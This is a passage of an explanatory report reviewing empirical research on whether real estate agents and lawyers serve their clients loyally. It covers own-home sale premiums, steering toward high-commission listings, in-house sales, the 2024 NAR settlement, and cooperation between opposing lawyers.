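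The most direct challenge concerns the quality of the houses. Levitt and Syverson had picked out 61 words and phrases from the advertisements. Liu, Nowak and Smith (2018), in *Does the Asset Pricing Premium Reflect Asymmetric or Incomplete Information?*, started with the 2,000 most common words and used a statistical procedure to keep each one that helped predict either the price or whether an agent owned the house. The second condition matters because a word that barely helps predict price can still indicate how agents' homes differ from others. The procedure kept more than 1,000 words.

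Without controls for the words in the advertisements, agents' homes sold for 4.0 per cent more in Phoenix and 3.3 per cent more in Atlanta. With those controls, the premium fell to 1.7 per cent in Phoenix and became too small to distinguish from zero in Atlanta. In a companion analysis of two-word phrases in Phoenix, houses with granite slabs or travertine floors sold for more and were more likely to belong to agents, while agents were less likely to own houses that needed "TLC". When Liu and colleagues shuffled the advertisements at random among the houses, the premium returned almost to its original level, so the drop was not an artefact of adding a thousand variables. They later published the analysis, with Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, as *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?* (2020).

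Controlling for the words in advertisements may also remove some real disloyalty from the estimates. Agents write the advertisements and may take more care over those for their own homes. If an agent forgets to mention a client's travertine floors, the comparison will count her house as one without them and attribute its low price to the house. Phrases about new features were also more common in advertisements for agents' own homes, which suggests that agents fix up their houses before selling. An agent who knows which repairs pay off and doesn't tell his clients is failing them, but comparing houses after the repairs won't reveal this. The estimates that don't control for the words are probably too high, and those that do may be somewhat too low.

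Liu and colleagues also found that, before they controlled for the advertisements, the premium grew between 2000 and 2013 in Phoenix and between 2007 and 2016 in Atlanta. This fits badly with the idea that the internet protects sellers, who had far better access to prices in those years than in the 1990s.

A second problem is that price and waiting time affect each other. Owners who hold out tend to get more, and owners who ask for more tend to wait longer. Hayunga and Munneke (2017), in *Examining Both Sides of the Transaction*, studied more than 200,000 sales around Dallas and Fort Worth. When they estimated price and time separately, as most earlier researchers had, agents' homes sold for 5.0 per cent more and took four days longer to sell. When they estimated the two together, with further controls, the premium fell to 2.1 per cent and the difference in time disappeared.

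Hayunga and Munneke also found that agents buying homes for themselves paid about 1.2 per cent less than ordinary buyers. An agent buying for himself has no client to mislead, so he must be good at finding bargains or negotiating. The same skill would help him sell his own home, but it doesn't excuse a poor result for a client, who is paying for that skill.

Sales by agents' relatives help separate the effect of skill from that of loyalty. Lopez (2019), in *Asymmetric Information and Personal Affiliations in Brokered Housing Transactions*, found that sellers with a real estate licence got about 1.6 per cent, or $3,200, more than others. Their unlicensed spouses, siblings and parents got about the same premium. It seems agents can get the higher price for someone else when they care enough about that person. Lopez also found smaller gaps where public property records were more informative,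 as Levitt and Syverson would predict.

### Agents who keep the whole commission

If agents are careless because they keep only a small share of the price, those who keep a larger share should be more careful. At the brokerage RE/MAX, agents pay the firm a fixed fee and keep the full commission. Levitt and Syverson describe a 2001 study in which the economists Henry Munneke and Abdullah Yavas compared RE/MAX agents with others and found no difference in price or time on the market. They thought the study's sample was too small to detect much. They also noted that RE/MAX probably attracts the most productive agents, which makes any comparison harder to interpret.

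The arithmetic suggests that a large difference was unlikely. A RE/MAX agent who keeps the full 3 per cent would earn $231 from an extra $7,700, but the 9.5 days would still cost him $271. Doubling his share reduces the conflict of interest but leaves most of it in place. Broxterman and Zhou cite a theoretical result that a seller and an agent who are equally averse to risk should split each extra dollar equally.

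Sellers could in principle give agents a better incentive by paying a low commission up to a certain price and a high one above it. But the seller has to choose the threshold, and she hired the agent because she doesn't know what the house is worth. An agent who bought the house outright and resold it would have the right incentive, but he would have to pay interest on it for months. Levitt and Syverson find it more puzzling that so few sellers pay an independent appraiser, who is cheap and has no stake in the sale.

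Reputation may do more than the fee to make agents serve their clients well. Broxterman and Zhou report a study by Turnbull and colleagues, which found that agents who became partners or principal brokers in their firms then appeared to treat clients' homes as they treated their own. Partners have more to lose if clients complain, though agents who are promoted may also differ from the rest.

### Homes sold without a broker

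Whether sellers would do better without an agent is hard to study in most of the United States, because for years they could put a home in the main listing database only by hiring a broker, and so bought the advice and the advertising together.

Only faculty and some senior staff can buy houses on the Stanford University campus, and the university runs a free listing service that nearly all sellers use. In *Do Real Estate Brokers Add Value When Listing Services Are Unbundled?*, Bernheim and Meer (2008) studied 755 sales there between 1980 and 2008, 133 of them through brokers. Homes sold through brokers fetched 43 per cent more on average, but this difference disappeared after adjusting for size, age, location and other features, because brokers had handled the better houses.

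Many of the houses sold more than once, and brokers were rare on campus in the 1980s but common after 2000, so Bernheim and Meer could compare how the price of the same house changed when its seller did and didn't use a broker. By this measure, using a broker reduced the price by 5.9 to 7.7 per cent, before commission. For the average house, the lower price and the commission together came to nearly $100,000. Sellers with brokers also set lower asking prices, and there is weak evidence that they sold somewhat faster.

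These estimates are imprecise because few sales involved brokers. For one estimate of 7.5 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 14 per cent. Sellers who use brokers might also be worse at bargaining, so Bernheim and Meer checked how the same households did when they bought campus homes. They found no sign that they were, though only 17 of those households had sold through a broker. One broker obtained prices about 9 per cent higher than the others did, but that comparison doesn't follow the same house over time.

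Stanford is an unusual housing market because buyers are few and easy to reach. In Madison, Wisconsin, many owners sell through a website without a broker. The economists Hendel, Nevo and Ortalo-Magné found no difference in price before commission between these owners and sellers who used brokers, but the owners without brokers took longer to sell and were less likely to succeed. Neither study suggests that brokers raise the price enough to cover their fee.

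Bernheim and Meer gave an early draft of their paper to the university's housing office in late 2006, and it circulated among homeowners. The share of sellers using brokers fell from 59.5 per cent in 2006 to 28.6 per cent in 2007. Other things may have changed that year, but a fall that steep suggests that many sellers had been unable to judge what their brokers were worth.

### No help from the buyer's agent

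Whatever the true size of the loss, it is one-sided disloyalty, because the seller's agent only has to persuade his own client.

Levitt and Syverson's data allow a partial check for collusion, because some buyers had no agent. If the two agents in a sale were colluding against the seller, clients' homes should have sold for less when the buyer had an agent too, but they sold for the same price either way. Agents' own homes did sell for 1.9 per cent more to buyers without agents, presumably because those buyers were easier to overcharge. An agent could have bargained as hard for a client, but he had a reason not to risk the sale, since he earned twice as much when there was no buyer's agent to share the commission. Buyers' agents have conflicts of their own, such as avoiding homes that offer them a low commission, which Barwick, Pathak and Wong (2017) documented in eastern Massachusetts in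 *Conflicts of Interest and Steering in Residential Brokerage*. The Chicago data can't rule out collusion between particular agents who knew each other well, because the comparison groups them with strangers.

An agent can also fail clients simply by being busy. Bian, Turnbull and Waller, whose study Broxterman and Zhou review, found that clients' homes sold for 1.4 per cent less and took 45 per cent longer to sell when the agent was also selling a home of his own. Some of that difference may come from competition between the two homes, if they appealed to the same buyers.

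## When brokers on both sides of a sale cooperate

An agent can talk a seller into a quick sale without help, but the brokers on opposite sides of an American home sale also relied on each other, because for about a century they shared one commission.

### One commission for two brokers

The seller's broker announced in advance how much of the commission would go to whoever brought a buyer. Brokers could see the offer in the local multiple listing service (MLS), the database where they share listings, but buyers generally could not. The National Association of Realtors (NAR), the industry's trade body, required an offer on every listing in its affiliated databases. The offer could be as low as $1, but Barry, Fried and Hatfield (2025) report in *Et Tu, Agent?* that in most US markets more than 99 per cent of sellers offered at least 2 per cent.

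Suppose a buyer's agent knows of two suitable houses, each priced at $500,000. One seller offers a commission of 2.5 per cent and the other 2 per cent. If he keeps 60 per cent of what his firm receives, as the median agent did in 2007, he earns $7,500 on the first house and $6,000 on the second. His client pays neither sum directly and can't see the difference. To earn an extra $1,500 through a higher price, he would have to let her overpay by $100,000. So the commission gives him a much stronger reason to favour a house than its price does. Guiding buyers away from low-commission homes is called steering, and an agent can do it by leaving a house off the list he sends.

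### The homes that agents avoid

Barwick and colleagues looked for steering in 653,475 listings from the Boston area between 1998 and 2011. About 59 per cent offered the buyer's agent a 2.5 per cent commission, and 31 per cent offered 2 per cent. Buyers couldn't see the rate, so if their agents were loyal, it should not have affected whether a house sold.

Homes offering less than 2.5 per cent were less likely to sell, but there could be innocent reasons. The houses might be worse, the sellers might be holding out for a high price, or the listing agents might be making less effort. Barwick and colleagues dealt with the first two by comparing the same house when it came up for sale more than once, and by treating a high asking price as a sign of a patient seller. For the third, they compared homes that paid the listing agent about the same. A $500,000 house at 2 per cent and a $400,000 house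 at 2.5 per cent both pay the listing agent $10,000, so the agent has equal reason to work on either.

| Homes compared | Chance of sale for low-commission homes, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Same market and year | 9 lower |
| Also similar in size, type and condition | 7 lower |
| Same house listed more than once, allowing for seller's patience and quality of agent and office | 5 lower |
| Same listing agent and year, nearly equal fee to that agent | 5 lower |
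| Same seller, different listings | 7 lower |

Only 56 per cent of the homes listed more than once sold on a given attempt, so 5 points is a sizeable loss. Low-commission homes that did sell took about eight days longer but sold for the same price. The chance of a sale rose with the commission offered. Homes with commissions of exactly 2.5 per cent were 3 points less likely to sell than those with higher commissions, and homes with commissions below 2.5 per cent were 8 points less likely.

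Barry and colleagues found the same pattern across the country. According to McCombs School of Business' *Lowering Commissions Can Slow Home Sales*, they compared the commissions on 265,000 listings in 30 markets, from June 2021 to February 2022, with local going rates. Homes with the lowest commissions took 33 per cent longer to sell and, in a typical market, were 75 per cent more likely not to sell. They also got fewer page views on the property website Redfin, which Barry and colleagues think is because agents didn't forward those listings to their clients. Fried, one of the researchers, used to work for REX, a low-fee brokerage with an interest in the question, but the results agree with those from Boston.

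Neither study measured how much buyers lost. A buyer whose agent hides one house may find another that suits her just as well, so the evidence of harm is stronger for the sellers who offered less.

### A going rate that needs no agreement

If nine of ten similar neighbouring houses offer buyers' agents 2.5 per cent and the tenth offers 2, an agent can show his client only the nine, and she will hardly feel short of choice. The tenth seller gets fewer visitors, although no agent has threatened her or spoken to another agent about her. If all ten offered 2 per cent, agents would have no reason to avoid any of them. But any one seller could then attract more visitors by offering 2.5, and her neighbours would have to match her, so all ten would pay more and none would gain an advantage. A single seller can therefore easily push the rate up, but loses visitors if she tries to bring it down alone.

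The Boston data fit this account. Low-commission homes did worse where more neighbouring homes had high commissions, and this effect was larger for condominiums, which are easier to substitute for one another. Low-commission listings by new independent firms were a further 2 percentage points less likely to sell. New firms that began with high commissions were 17 per cent more likely to reach the top quarter of the market by revenue than those that began with low ones.

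Some of the punishment may be deliberate. If a brokerage had listed many homes at low commissions over the previous three years, its current listings were less likely to sell, whatever commission they offered. This suggests other agents remembered the brokerage's past commissions, as they would need to for the kind of retaliation that repeated-game models describe. It could also mean that such firms were worse at selling, though Barwick and colleagues controlled for several measures of a firm's quality. In a survey they cite, half of 503 agents agreed that some brokers don't compete on commission because they fear retaliation.

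The custom started with explicit rules. Under the Realtors' first code of ethics, from 1913, members were to charge the commission set by their local board and be ready to split it equally with a cooperating broker. Boston's real estate exchange published a commission schedule. Its rate had reached 5 per cent by 1940, and that was still the most common rate in Boston 70 years later.

Steering doesn't fully explain why sellers kept paying the higher commission. On an average Boston home, worth $479,000, a total commission of 4 per cent instead of 5 saved $4,790. Low-commission homes took about 20 days longer to sell, counting relisted homes from their first listing. Barwick and colleagues use an annual ownership cost of 5.3 per cent of a home's value, which puts the cost of a 20-day delay at about $1,400. A patient seller should often have taken the lower rate, even though the house was somewhat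 more likely not to sell. Barwick and colleagues suggest that sellers who need the money for their next house, or who dislike risk, may reasonably refuse. But many sellers probably never made the choice. Seventy per cent spoke to only one agent before hiring, and Barwick and colleagues could use the brokerage office, place, year and type of property to predict whether a listing offered a low commission, with 91 per cent accuracy.

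By this report's tests, an agent who skips a house to earn a higher commission on another shows one-sided disloyalty to his buyer. The going commission rate is closer to collusion because brokers on both sides gain from it and their clients pay for it, though a shared expectation is enough to maintain it.

### When one firm represents both sides

In about a fifth of North American home sales, the buyer's and seller's agents work for the same brokerage. In *Understanding In-House Transactions in the Real Estate Brokerage Industry*, Han and Hong (2015) studied how many of these sales happen because the house suits the buyer and how many because agents promote their firm's own listings. Firms often pay agents a bonus for in-house sales, which clear the firm's listings faster and bring in both halves of the commission. Under the usual MLS agreement, the buyer's agent was also legally a sub-agent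 of the seller's agent and owed duties to the seller, which many buyers didn't realise.

Han and Hong studied more than 200,000 sales in one large metropolitan area between 2001 and 2009. They couldn't see the bonuses, so they used two signs that an agent had reason to want one. The first was working for a firm that takes a cut of every commission, because such firms gain more from in-house sales than firms whose agents pay a fixed fee and keep the rest. The second was a commission below the usual 2.5 per cent, because a bonus matters more to an agent earning less on the sale. Agents at firms that took a cut were 1.1 percentage points more likely to make an in-house sale, and 4.2 points more likely when the commission was also low.

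This might only show that such firms are better at matching their own clients. But in March 2006 a new law required agents to tell both clients in writing when they were serving both sides. The warning couldn't change how well a house suited a buyer, though it could make her more wary of her agent's advice. After the law took effect, most of the link between agents' pay and in-house sales disappeared, which is good evidence that agents had been pushing their firms' listings.

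To estimate how much of this hurt buyers, Han and Hong inferred each buyer's tastes from the house she bought and from what the market charged for features such as an extra bedroom. They then compared that house's value to her with the value of similar houses listed by other firms. In 64.3 per cent of in-house sales, the buyer did at least as well as she would have elsewhere, or other firms had no comparable house available. In the other 35.7 per cent, she would have done better with another firm's listing. Before the law, the median loss in these sales was about $18,400.

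The 35.7 per cent is an upper limit on the bad matches caused by promotion, because some of those buyers may have accepted a slightly worse house for an easier purchase. It probably understates how often agents promoted their firm's listings, since they may also have promoted houses that were the best ones for their buyers. The method also relies on inferring a buyer's tastes from a choice that her agent may have distorted, which works only if those distortions are unrelated to the features of the house.

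In-house sales fell from 19.4 to 17.4 per cent of the total after the law. Han and Hong estimate that the share would have been 18.8 per cent without it, so disclosure accounts for about 70 per cent of the fall. Sellers can lose as well. Han and Hong cite a study of Hawaii by Gardiner and colleagues, in which homes sold faster and for less when one firm represented both sides, and both effects weakened after a 1984 disclosure law. Two agents trading easy deals would be expected to produce quicker sales at worse prices, although here their shared employer, which profits from both sides of the sale, had created the incentive.

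### The Realtors verdict and its aftermath

In October 2023 a Missouri jury found NAR and others liable for colluding to keep commissions high and awarded $1.8 billion. The following March, as Fortune (2024) reported, NAR agreed to pay about $418 million and to ban offers of compensation from the MLS. The settlement also required buyers' agents to sign a written agreement with a client before showing her a home. The rules took effect in August 2024. Sellers could still offer to pay the buyer's agent, but only outside the MLS.

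The average commission for buyers' agents has barely changed since the NAR settlement. It was 2.43 per cent when NAR announced the settlement in early 2024 and 2.36 per cent when the rules took effect, a difference of $280 on a $400,000 home. By the third quarter of 2025 it was back to 2.42 per cent, according to Redfin's *The Average Buyer’s Agent Commission has Risen Slightly* (2025). *Post-Settlement, Buyer Agent Commissions Remain Unchanged* (2024), which used data from large brokerages covering about 17 per cent of the market, also found no change in the first months. Doyle's *Nearly Two Years After the NAR Settlement, Compensation Hasn’t Changed Much* (July 2026) reported much the same.

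Research by the trade publication RISMedia, cited in Axios' *Why broker fees have barely changed since the big settlement* (2025), found a larger drop, with the average commission falling from 5.64 per cent before the change to 4.96 per cent in the months after it. Figures that high must cover both brokers, while Redfin's cover only the buyer's, but the two are still hard to reconcile. If the buyer's side hardly moved, sellers' brokers would have had to cut their rates by more than half a percentage point in a few months, and the new rules did little to make them do that. The Redfin series has the advantage of tracking completed sales quarter by quarter, and it agrees with the brokerage data.

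Averages like Redfin's can also miss changes in who hires an agent. Jefferson Duarte and David Zhang of Rice University combined administrative records with a large survey of agents. *More Unrepresented Buyers, More Experienced Agents* (Burdick, 2025) reports their finding that commissions did not fall, but more buyers went without an agent and those who hired one chose more experienced agents. If the buyers most sensitive to cost stopped using agents, the average commission among the rest could hold steady while buyers as a group paid less.

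The rate may have held for at least three reasons. Redfin credits a slow market, in which sellers needed buyers and could not easily refuse to pay the buyers' agents. Agents can also still find out what a seller will pay. The chief executive of eXp Realty complained in RISMedia that some buyers' agents were booking viewings, phoning to ask about compensation and then cancelling, which he called steering. Finally, steering may never have mattered as much as the plaintiffs thought. Econlib argues that the lawsuit misjudged NAR's market power and that hiding the offers did little for buyers.

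These are hard to tell apart because the rules changed everywhere at once, leaving no unaffected market for comparison. The exception is the requirement for written agreements, which 15 states already had. Inman (2025), a real estate news site, reported that a Federal Reserve (2025) study of two decades of commissions, by Rupkatha Banerjee and Andrew Paciorek, found that these state laws had made no difference to commissions. So half of the settlement's remedy had already failed to lower commissions in the states that tried it.

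### The case for cooperation

NAR has long denied that steering is common. Its spokesman said that brokers who showed only high-commission homes "wouldn't be in business very long", because buyers would go elsewhere. That would be true if buyers could tell which homes brokers weren't showing them, but the Boston and national results suggest that too few could for this to deter steering.

The better defence of cooperation is that when brokers share their listings, a buyer can see nearly every home for sale through any agent. Han and Hong's estimates support this. In sales between different firms, 95.3 per cent of buyers were well matched, against 64.3 per cent in-house, though many of the first group had no comparable house inside their agent's firm. Recent experience with private listings supports it too. In late 2024 the brokerage Compass announced "Private Exclusives", homes available only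 to buyers who work with a Compass agent. In a survey of 223 housing counsellors in 37 states, reported in Consumer Federation of America's *Escalating Housing Costs, Hidden Listings* (2026), nearly half said that private listings at least sometimes made it hard for their clients to find homes. Private listings also bring back the incentive that Han and Hong measured, because a firm that doesn't share its listings is more likely to earn both halves of the commission.

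This is an argument for sharing listings, which brokers can do without making sellers pay the buyer's agent. The industry's main argument for having sellers pay is that many buyers are short of cash. A 2.5 per cent fee on a $400,000 home is $10,000, and a buyer who had to pay it herself would need that money on top of her deposit. When the seller pays, the cost becomes part of the price and the buyer can borrow it. To address this problem, the Consumer Federation of America (2024), which supported the change, proposed that buyers ask sellers for a contribution and that regulators make it easier to add the fee to a mortgage. Two years later, Inman (2026) reported that the housing counsellors did not think commissions were what kept most first-time buyers out of the market. But most sellers were still paying, so the survey is little evidence of what would happen if they stopped.

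Economic models give mixed results on changing how agents are paid. *Real Estate Commissions and Homebuying* (Grochulski and Wang, 2024) argues that buyers search inefficiently when showings are free and agents earn 3 per cent from the seller, and that charging for agents' actual costs could be worth nearly $40 billion a year. *NAR Settlement, House Prices, and Consumer Welfare* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2024) finds that lower commissions would raise house prices, because owners expect to pay less when they sell. Most of the gain would go to existing homeowners, and some buyers with little cash could be priced out.

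Buyers who respond by going without an agent save a fee but have no one representing them, and many will deal directly with the seller's agent. Chicago agents selling their own homes got an extra 1.9 per cent from such buyers. On a $400,000 house that would come to $7,600, or about three quarters of the fee those buyers would have saved.

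## Civil lawyers who know each other: laboratory and docket evidence

Opposing lawyers don't share a fee as brokers do, so if they cooperate, it is probably because they expect to meet again. Gilson and Mnookin thought clients could benefit by hiring lawyers with a reputation for cooperating. Researchers have since tested the idea on law students and looked for signs of it in court records.

### Choosing a cooperative lawyer in the laboratory

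In *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation*, Croson and Mnookin (1997) had 86 Harvard law students each hire a lawyer for a ten-round lawsuit played for cash. Each round was a prisoner's dilemma with the same structure as Gilson and Mnookin's litigation game. Over the ten rounds, two students whose lawyers always cooperated would earn $5 each, and two whose lawyers always defected would earn $3 each. If one lawyer always cooperated and the other always defected, the defector's client would earn $7 and the cooperator's client $1.

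The lawyers were fixed rules, not people. One always cooperated, one always defected, and a third followed any mixture of moves that the student wrote down in advance. Forty students simply chose a lawyer. The other 46 also chose one, but those who picked the cooperative lawyer could switch for free before play began if their opponent had not picked it too.

| First choice of lawyer | No chance to switch | Chance to switch |
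|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 7 | 35 |
| Always defects | 17 | 6 |
| Mixture | 16 | 5 |

The chance to switch lawyers raised the share of students choosing the cooperative one from 17.5 to 76.1 per cent. Of the 35 students who chose the cooperative lawyer when they could switch, nine drew an opponent with a different kind of lawyer. All nine switched, six to the lawyer who always defected and three to a mixture. Croson and Mnookin report that 80.4 per cent of moves were cooperative in the group that could switch, against 39 per cent in the group that could not, but the 80.4 per cent is based on the students' first choices. By Croson and Mnookin's own numbers, about 64 per cent of moves were cooperative after the nine switches, and 26 of the 46 students ended up in lawsuits where both lawyers always cooperated.

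Every student in the experiment had a lawyer, so it can't directly show whether having one helps. Croson and Mnookin therefore compared their results with a 1966 experiment by L. G. Morehous, in which 96 pairs of undergraduates played a similar ten-round game themselves and cooperated 42 per cent of the time. In their own experiment, students who couldn't switch lawyers cooperated 39 per cent of the time. Delegation alone seems to have made little difference, and most of the gain came from being able to see the opponent's choice and respond to it.

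Lawyers like these couldn't betray anyone. They had no fee to earn, no other clients and no future cases, and the experiment's design guaranteed that their reputations were accurate. Croson and Mnookin acknowledged that they had kept the theory's demanding assumptions about reputations and switching. The experiment is therefore good evidence that clients will choose a cooperative lawyer when it is safe to do so, but it doesn't show whether a real lawyer would stay loyal to the client who chose her.

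Agents who can make their own decisions may make bargaining harder. In *Bargaining through agents*, Schotter et al. (2000) asked why real negotiations often break down even though people bargain very efficiently face to face in the laboratory. Their explanation is that agents usually conduct real negotiations.

### Lawyers who cancel each other out

Towns and police unions in New Jersey faced a similar dilemma with much more money at stake. Between 1978 and 1995, if a town could not agree on pay with its police or firefighters, each side made a final offer and an arbitrator had to choose one of the two. *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl, 2013) compares the results of 814 cases according to who had hired a lawyer. The table gives the percentage of cases the town won.

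| | Union without a lawyer | Union with a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Town without a lawyer | 41% | 19% |
| Town with a lawyer | 71% | 45% |

A lawyer made a large difference when only one side had one. After allowing for the size of the offers and the year, Ashenfelter and colleagues estimated that a union's lawyer increased the raise that arbitrators favoured by 2.12 percentage points, and a town's lawyer reduced it by 2.48. They valued a permanent 1 per cent raise for one officer at $2,000 to $3,000. For a force of 20 officers, the union's lawyer was therefore worth at least $85,000 if the town had none, and typically charged about $5,000. The same reasoning applied to the town, although its lawyer might cost $15,000. When both sides hired lawyers, the effects roughly cancelled out, so they could spend $20,000 between them and expect much the same award as if neither had.

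Both sides learned to hire lawyers. Both had one in 30 per cent of cases in 1978 and in 67 per cent in 1990–95. Towns new to arbitration hired a lawyer 57 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for towns on at least their fifth case. Lawyers also brought some early benefit beyond winning. In the first six years, the gap between the two offers was about 0.6 percentage points smaller when the town had a lawyer, perhaps because the lawyer talked the town out of an unrealistic offer, but that effect later disappeared.

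Lawyers might have turned down weak cases, which would make them look more effective than they were. Ashenfelter and colleagues think this matters less in pay disputes, because a lawyer can improve a weak case by persuading the client to make a more reasonable offer. The same pattern appeared in Pittsburgh, where arbitrators awarded plaintiffs 60 per cent of their claims when neither side had a lawyer and 65 per cent when both did. After a one-third contingency fee, the plaintiffs with lawyers would have kept about 43 per cent of their claims.

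These clients lost money even though their lawyers may have been entirely loyal. We would mistake an arms race for disloyalty if we judged the lawyers by what both clients would have had without them.

The New Jersey parties' failure to reach a truce is harder to explain. Towns and unions negotiate with each other year after year, and each could see when the other had hired a lawyer and respond, as the law students could. But a case usually lasted several months and sometimes more than a year, so a side that hired a lawyer first had an advantage until the other did the same. The students could switch before the first round, so they lost nothing by having trusted the opponent. Ashenfelter and colleagues note that there would be no dilemma if a party could match its opponent instantly. Their data also don't show which lawyers were known for cooperating, so a pair of cooperative lawyers might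 still have done better.

### Faster cases between repeat opponents

Neither of these studies looked at whether the opposing lawyers knew each other. Johnston and Waldfogel (2002), in *Does Repeat Play Elicit Cooperation*, looked at this in roughly 2,000 civil cases filed in 1994 in the federal court for eastern Pennsylvania. They added the names of the lawyers and firms to existing case records to find pairs of opposing lawyers who met repeatedly in the data. Cases between these pairs ended sooner and were more likely to settle.

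Lawyers who handle many routine claims will close cases quickly against anyone and will also keep meeting the same opponents, which alone could make it look as if familiarity speeds up cases. Johnston and Waldfogel therefore controlled for how fast each lawyer usually worked, so they come close to comparing the same lawyer's cases against familiar opponents and against strangers. Familiar pairs might still get simpler cases if they specialise in a field where most disputes are simple. On the other hand, some lawyers who met only once in the 1994 cases must have known each other from other years, which would make the measured effect of familiarity too small.

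A fast settlement can serve a claimant as well as a slow one. Suppose two lawyers who trust each other settle a claim in four months for $50,000, with $5,000 in legal fees, while two strangers would have settled it after a year for $60,000, with $15,000 in fees. The claimant gets $45,000 either way, and gets it sooner from the lawyers who know each other. If those lawyers had settled for $40,000 instead, she would have been $10,000 worse off, but a record of when and how the case ended would be the same.

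Johnston and Waldfogel's result does at least count against the idea that familiar lawyers usually drag out cases together to earn more fees.

### Clients who never heard the forecast

In some courts the client needs a quick settlement and the lawyer gets in the way. Sadka, Seira and Woodruff (2018), in *Information and Bargaining through Agents*, ran an experiment in Mexico City's main labour court, where dismissed workers sue for severance pay. They used about 5,000 finished cases to build a model that forecast how a case would end and how much the worker would collect. They then gave forecasts to the parties in randomly selected live cases.

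In the first round of the experiment, the forecast raised settlements on the day of the hearing by 75 per cent, and a second round had a similar effect. But the forecast had this effect only when the worker was present and had a private lawyer. Workers attended 18 per cent of the time, while their lawyers were almost always there. If the lawyers had passed the forecast on, the absent workers' cases should have settled more often over the following months, but they had not done so even three and a half years later.

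The settlements seem to have been good for most workers. Those in the forecast group were 6.7 per cent more likely to have settled and 7.3 per cent less likely to have lost in court, but only 0.4 per cent less likely to have won there. So the extra settlements mostly replaced losses in court, and the typical worker collected more once Sadka and colleagues adjusted for how long payment took.

The lawyers had reasons to prefer waiting. A private lawyer in this court usually charged about $100 to file a case and took 30 per cent of whatever the worker recovered. A lawyer with many cases can withstand losing some and waiting years for others, but a worker who has just lost her job cannot. In this court, lawyers on contingent fees settled too rarely rather than too soon.

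Sadka and colleagues could randomise the forecast but not which workers attended the hearing. Those who came may have been more eager to settle than those who stayed away, and some lawyers may have disbelieved the forecast instead of hiding it. Still, this is strong evidence that many of these lawyers did not pass on what their clients needed to know. That is one-sided disloyalty, since it required nothing from the employers' lawyers.

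### Former allies on opposite sides

*When Friends Become Foes* (Uribe, Sytch and Kim, 2019, Administrative Science Quarterly) studies what happens when lawyers who once worked together become opponents. When a company sues several others over a patent, the defendants' lawyers often work closely together, even though they come from different firms. A few years later, two of them may represent new clients on opposite sides of a case. American ethics rules restrict lawyers from acting against former clients but not against former allies.

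The sample was 4,913 intellectual property lawsuits, mostly over patents, filed in US federal courts between 2000 and 2015. They involved 21,757 outside lawyers and 11,206 companies. For each case, Uribe and colleagues calculated the share of opposing lawyer pairs who had previously worked on the same side. They measured conflict by whether the case went to trial and how long it lasted.

When the clients had no history with each other, cases ended sooner if the opposing lawyers were former allies, and there is weaker evidence that fewer went to trial. The effect reversed when the companies had already fought each other in court, competed in the same industry, or held patents that cited each other's. If a fifth of the pairs of opposing lawyers were former allies, the estimated chance of a trial was 14 per cent for companies that had never sued each other and 18 per cent for old adversaries.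 If none were, it was 16 to 18 per cent regardless of the companies' history. Uribe and colleagues' model implies much larger effects when all the lawyers are former allies, including about 30 extra months of litigation for old adversaries, but there were only 34 such cases.

Their explanation is that the lawyers are trying to prove their loyalty. A client who distrusts the other side may have doubts about a lawyer who used to work with its counsel, so the lawyer makes a point of being difficult. One in-house lawyer told them, "I may not want someone who's afraid of hurting their relationship".

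To measure this hostility, they counted the entries in each court record that mentioned an agreement between the opposing lawyers, such as extra time to file a document or a new date for a hearing. Lawyers generally decide these matters themselves, and can refuse without affecting the merits of the case. Former allies made fewer such agreements when their clients were adversaries or competitors. This drop accounted for 8 to 24 per cent of the added chance of a trial and less than a tenth of the added length. So either the measure misses much of the hostility or something else also contributes.

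The hostility might have been for show. The sociologist Erving Goffman described American lawyers who waited for a recess to be friendly with opposing counsel, so that their clients wouldn't see. To find out whether such friendliness hurt clients financially, Uribe and colleagues looked at the share prices of 1,063 listed companies when their lawsuits ended, and measured how far each price moved beyond what the overall market would predict. Companies lost an average of more than $120 million in value when they were old adversaries and their lawyers were former allies. The study found no clear effect for companies that were only competitors.

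Share prices are a rough measure of how well a lawyer did. Most settlements are confidential, so investors may be guessing at the terms, and a company's share price may already reflect an expected bad outcome. Even so, one lawyer outwitting the other would not easily explain an average loss across both sides.

Uribe and colleagues considered whether the lawyers were colluding to run up fees. They argue that colluding lawyers would prolong a case and then settle it, because they can't control the outcome of a trial, whereas these cases went to trial more often. This isn't decisive, because lawyers also bill many hours for a trial. A better argument against collusion is that the effect depended on how the clients felt about each other, which should matter little to two lawyers padding their bills. Each lawyer seems to have been independently disloyal to their own client, or perhaps too obedient,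 since some of these clients wanted a fight.

### Who is watching the lawyers

The Pennsylvania and patent studies mostly concern different clients, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Johnston and Waldfogel noted that opposing litigants rarely met more than once, so few of the Pennsylvania clients would have been old enemies. In the patent cases, lawyers who were former allies also finished sooner when their clients were not old enemies. The Pennsylvania lawyers knew each other as past opponents and the patent lawyers as past partners, but in both groups, lawyers who knew each other finished sooner unless the client had a reason to be suspicious.

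A lawyer who deals with the same people for years benefits from a reputation among them for being easy to work with, but a suspicious client may prefer proof that she isn't. Some further evidence from the patent cases suggests that lawyers adjust to whoever is watching. Opposing lawyers were less cooperative in the 264 cases where a company's in-house lawyers took part. They were also much less cooperative if they were currently on the same side in another case, when a client would have the most reason to worry. If that other case had ended, there was no clear effect. In-house lawyers can watch closely, which the thousands of plaintiffs behind a lead lawyer in a mass tort cannot do.

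Selection is a less convincing explanation for the hostility. A company planning a fight might hire particular lawyers for it, but Uribe and colleagues found no sign that defendants chose counsel because of past work with the plaintiff's lawyers. The pattern of hostility also held among junior lawyers, whom law firms, rather than clients, usually assign to cases. Johnston and Waldfogel adjusted for each lawyer's speed, but this is a weaker safeguard against selection because it can't show why certain pairs kept meeting.

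The studies also differ in how much they can reveal about clients.

| Study | What it measured for clients | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Croson and Mnookin | Cash earned in a game | Lawyers with interests of their own |
| Ashenfelter and colleagues | Pay awards, set against typical legal fees | Whether the lawyers knew each other |
| Johnston and Waldfogel | Speed and settlement | What clients received after fees |
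| Sadka and colleagues | Money workers collected | Whether the lawyers knew each other |
| Uribe and colleagues | Share price when the case ended | Deals that helped one company at the other's expense |

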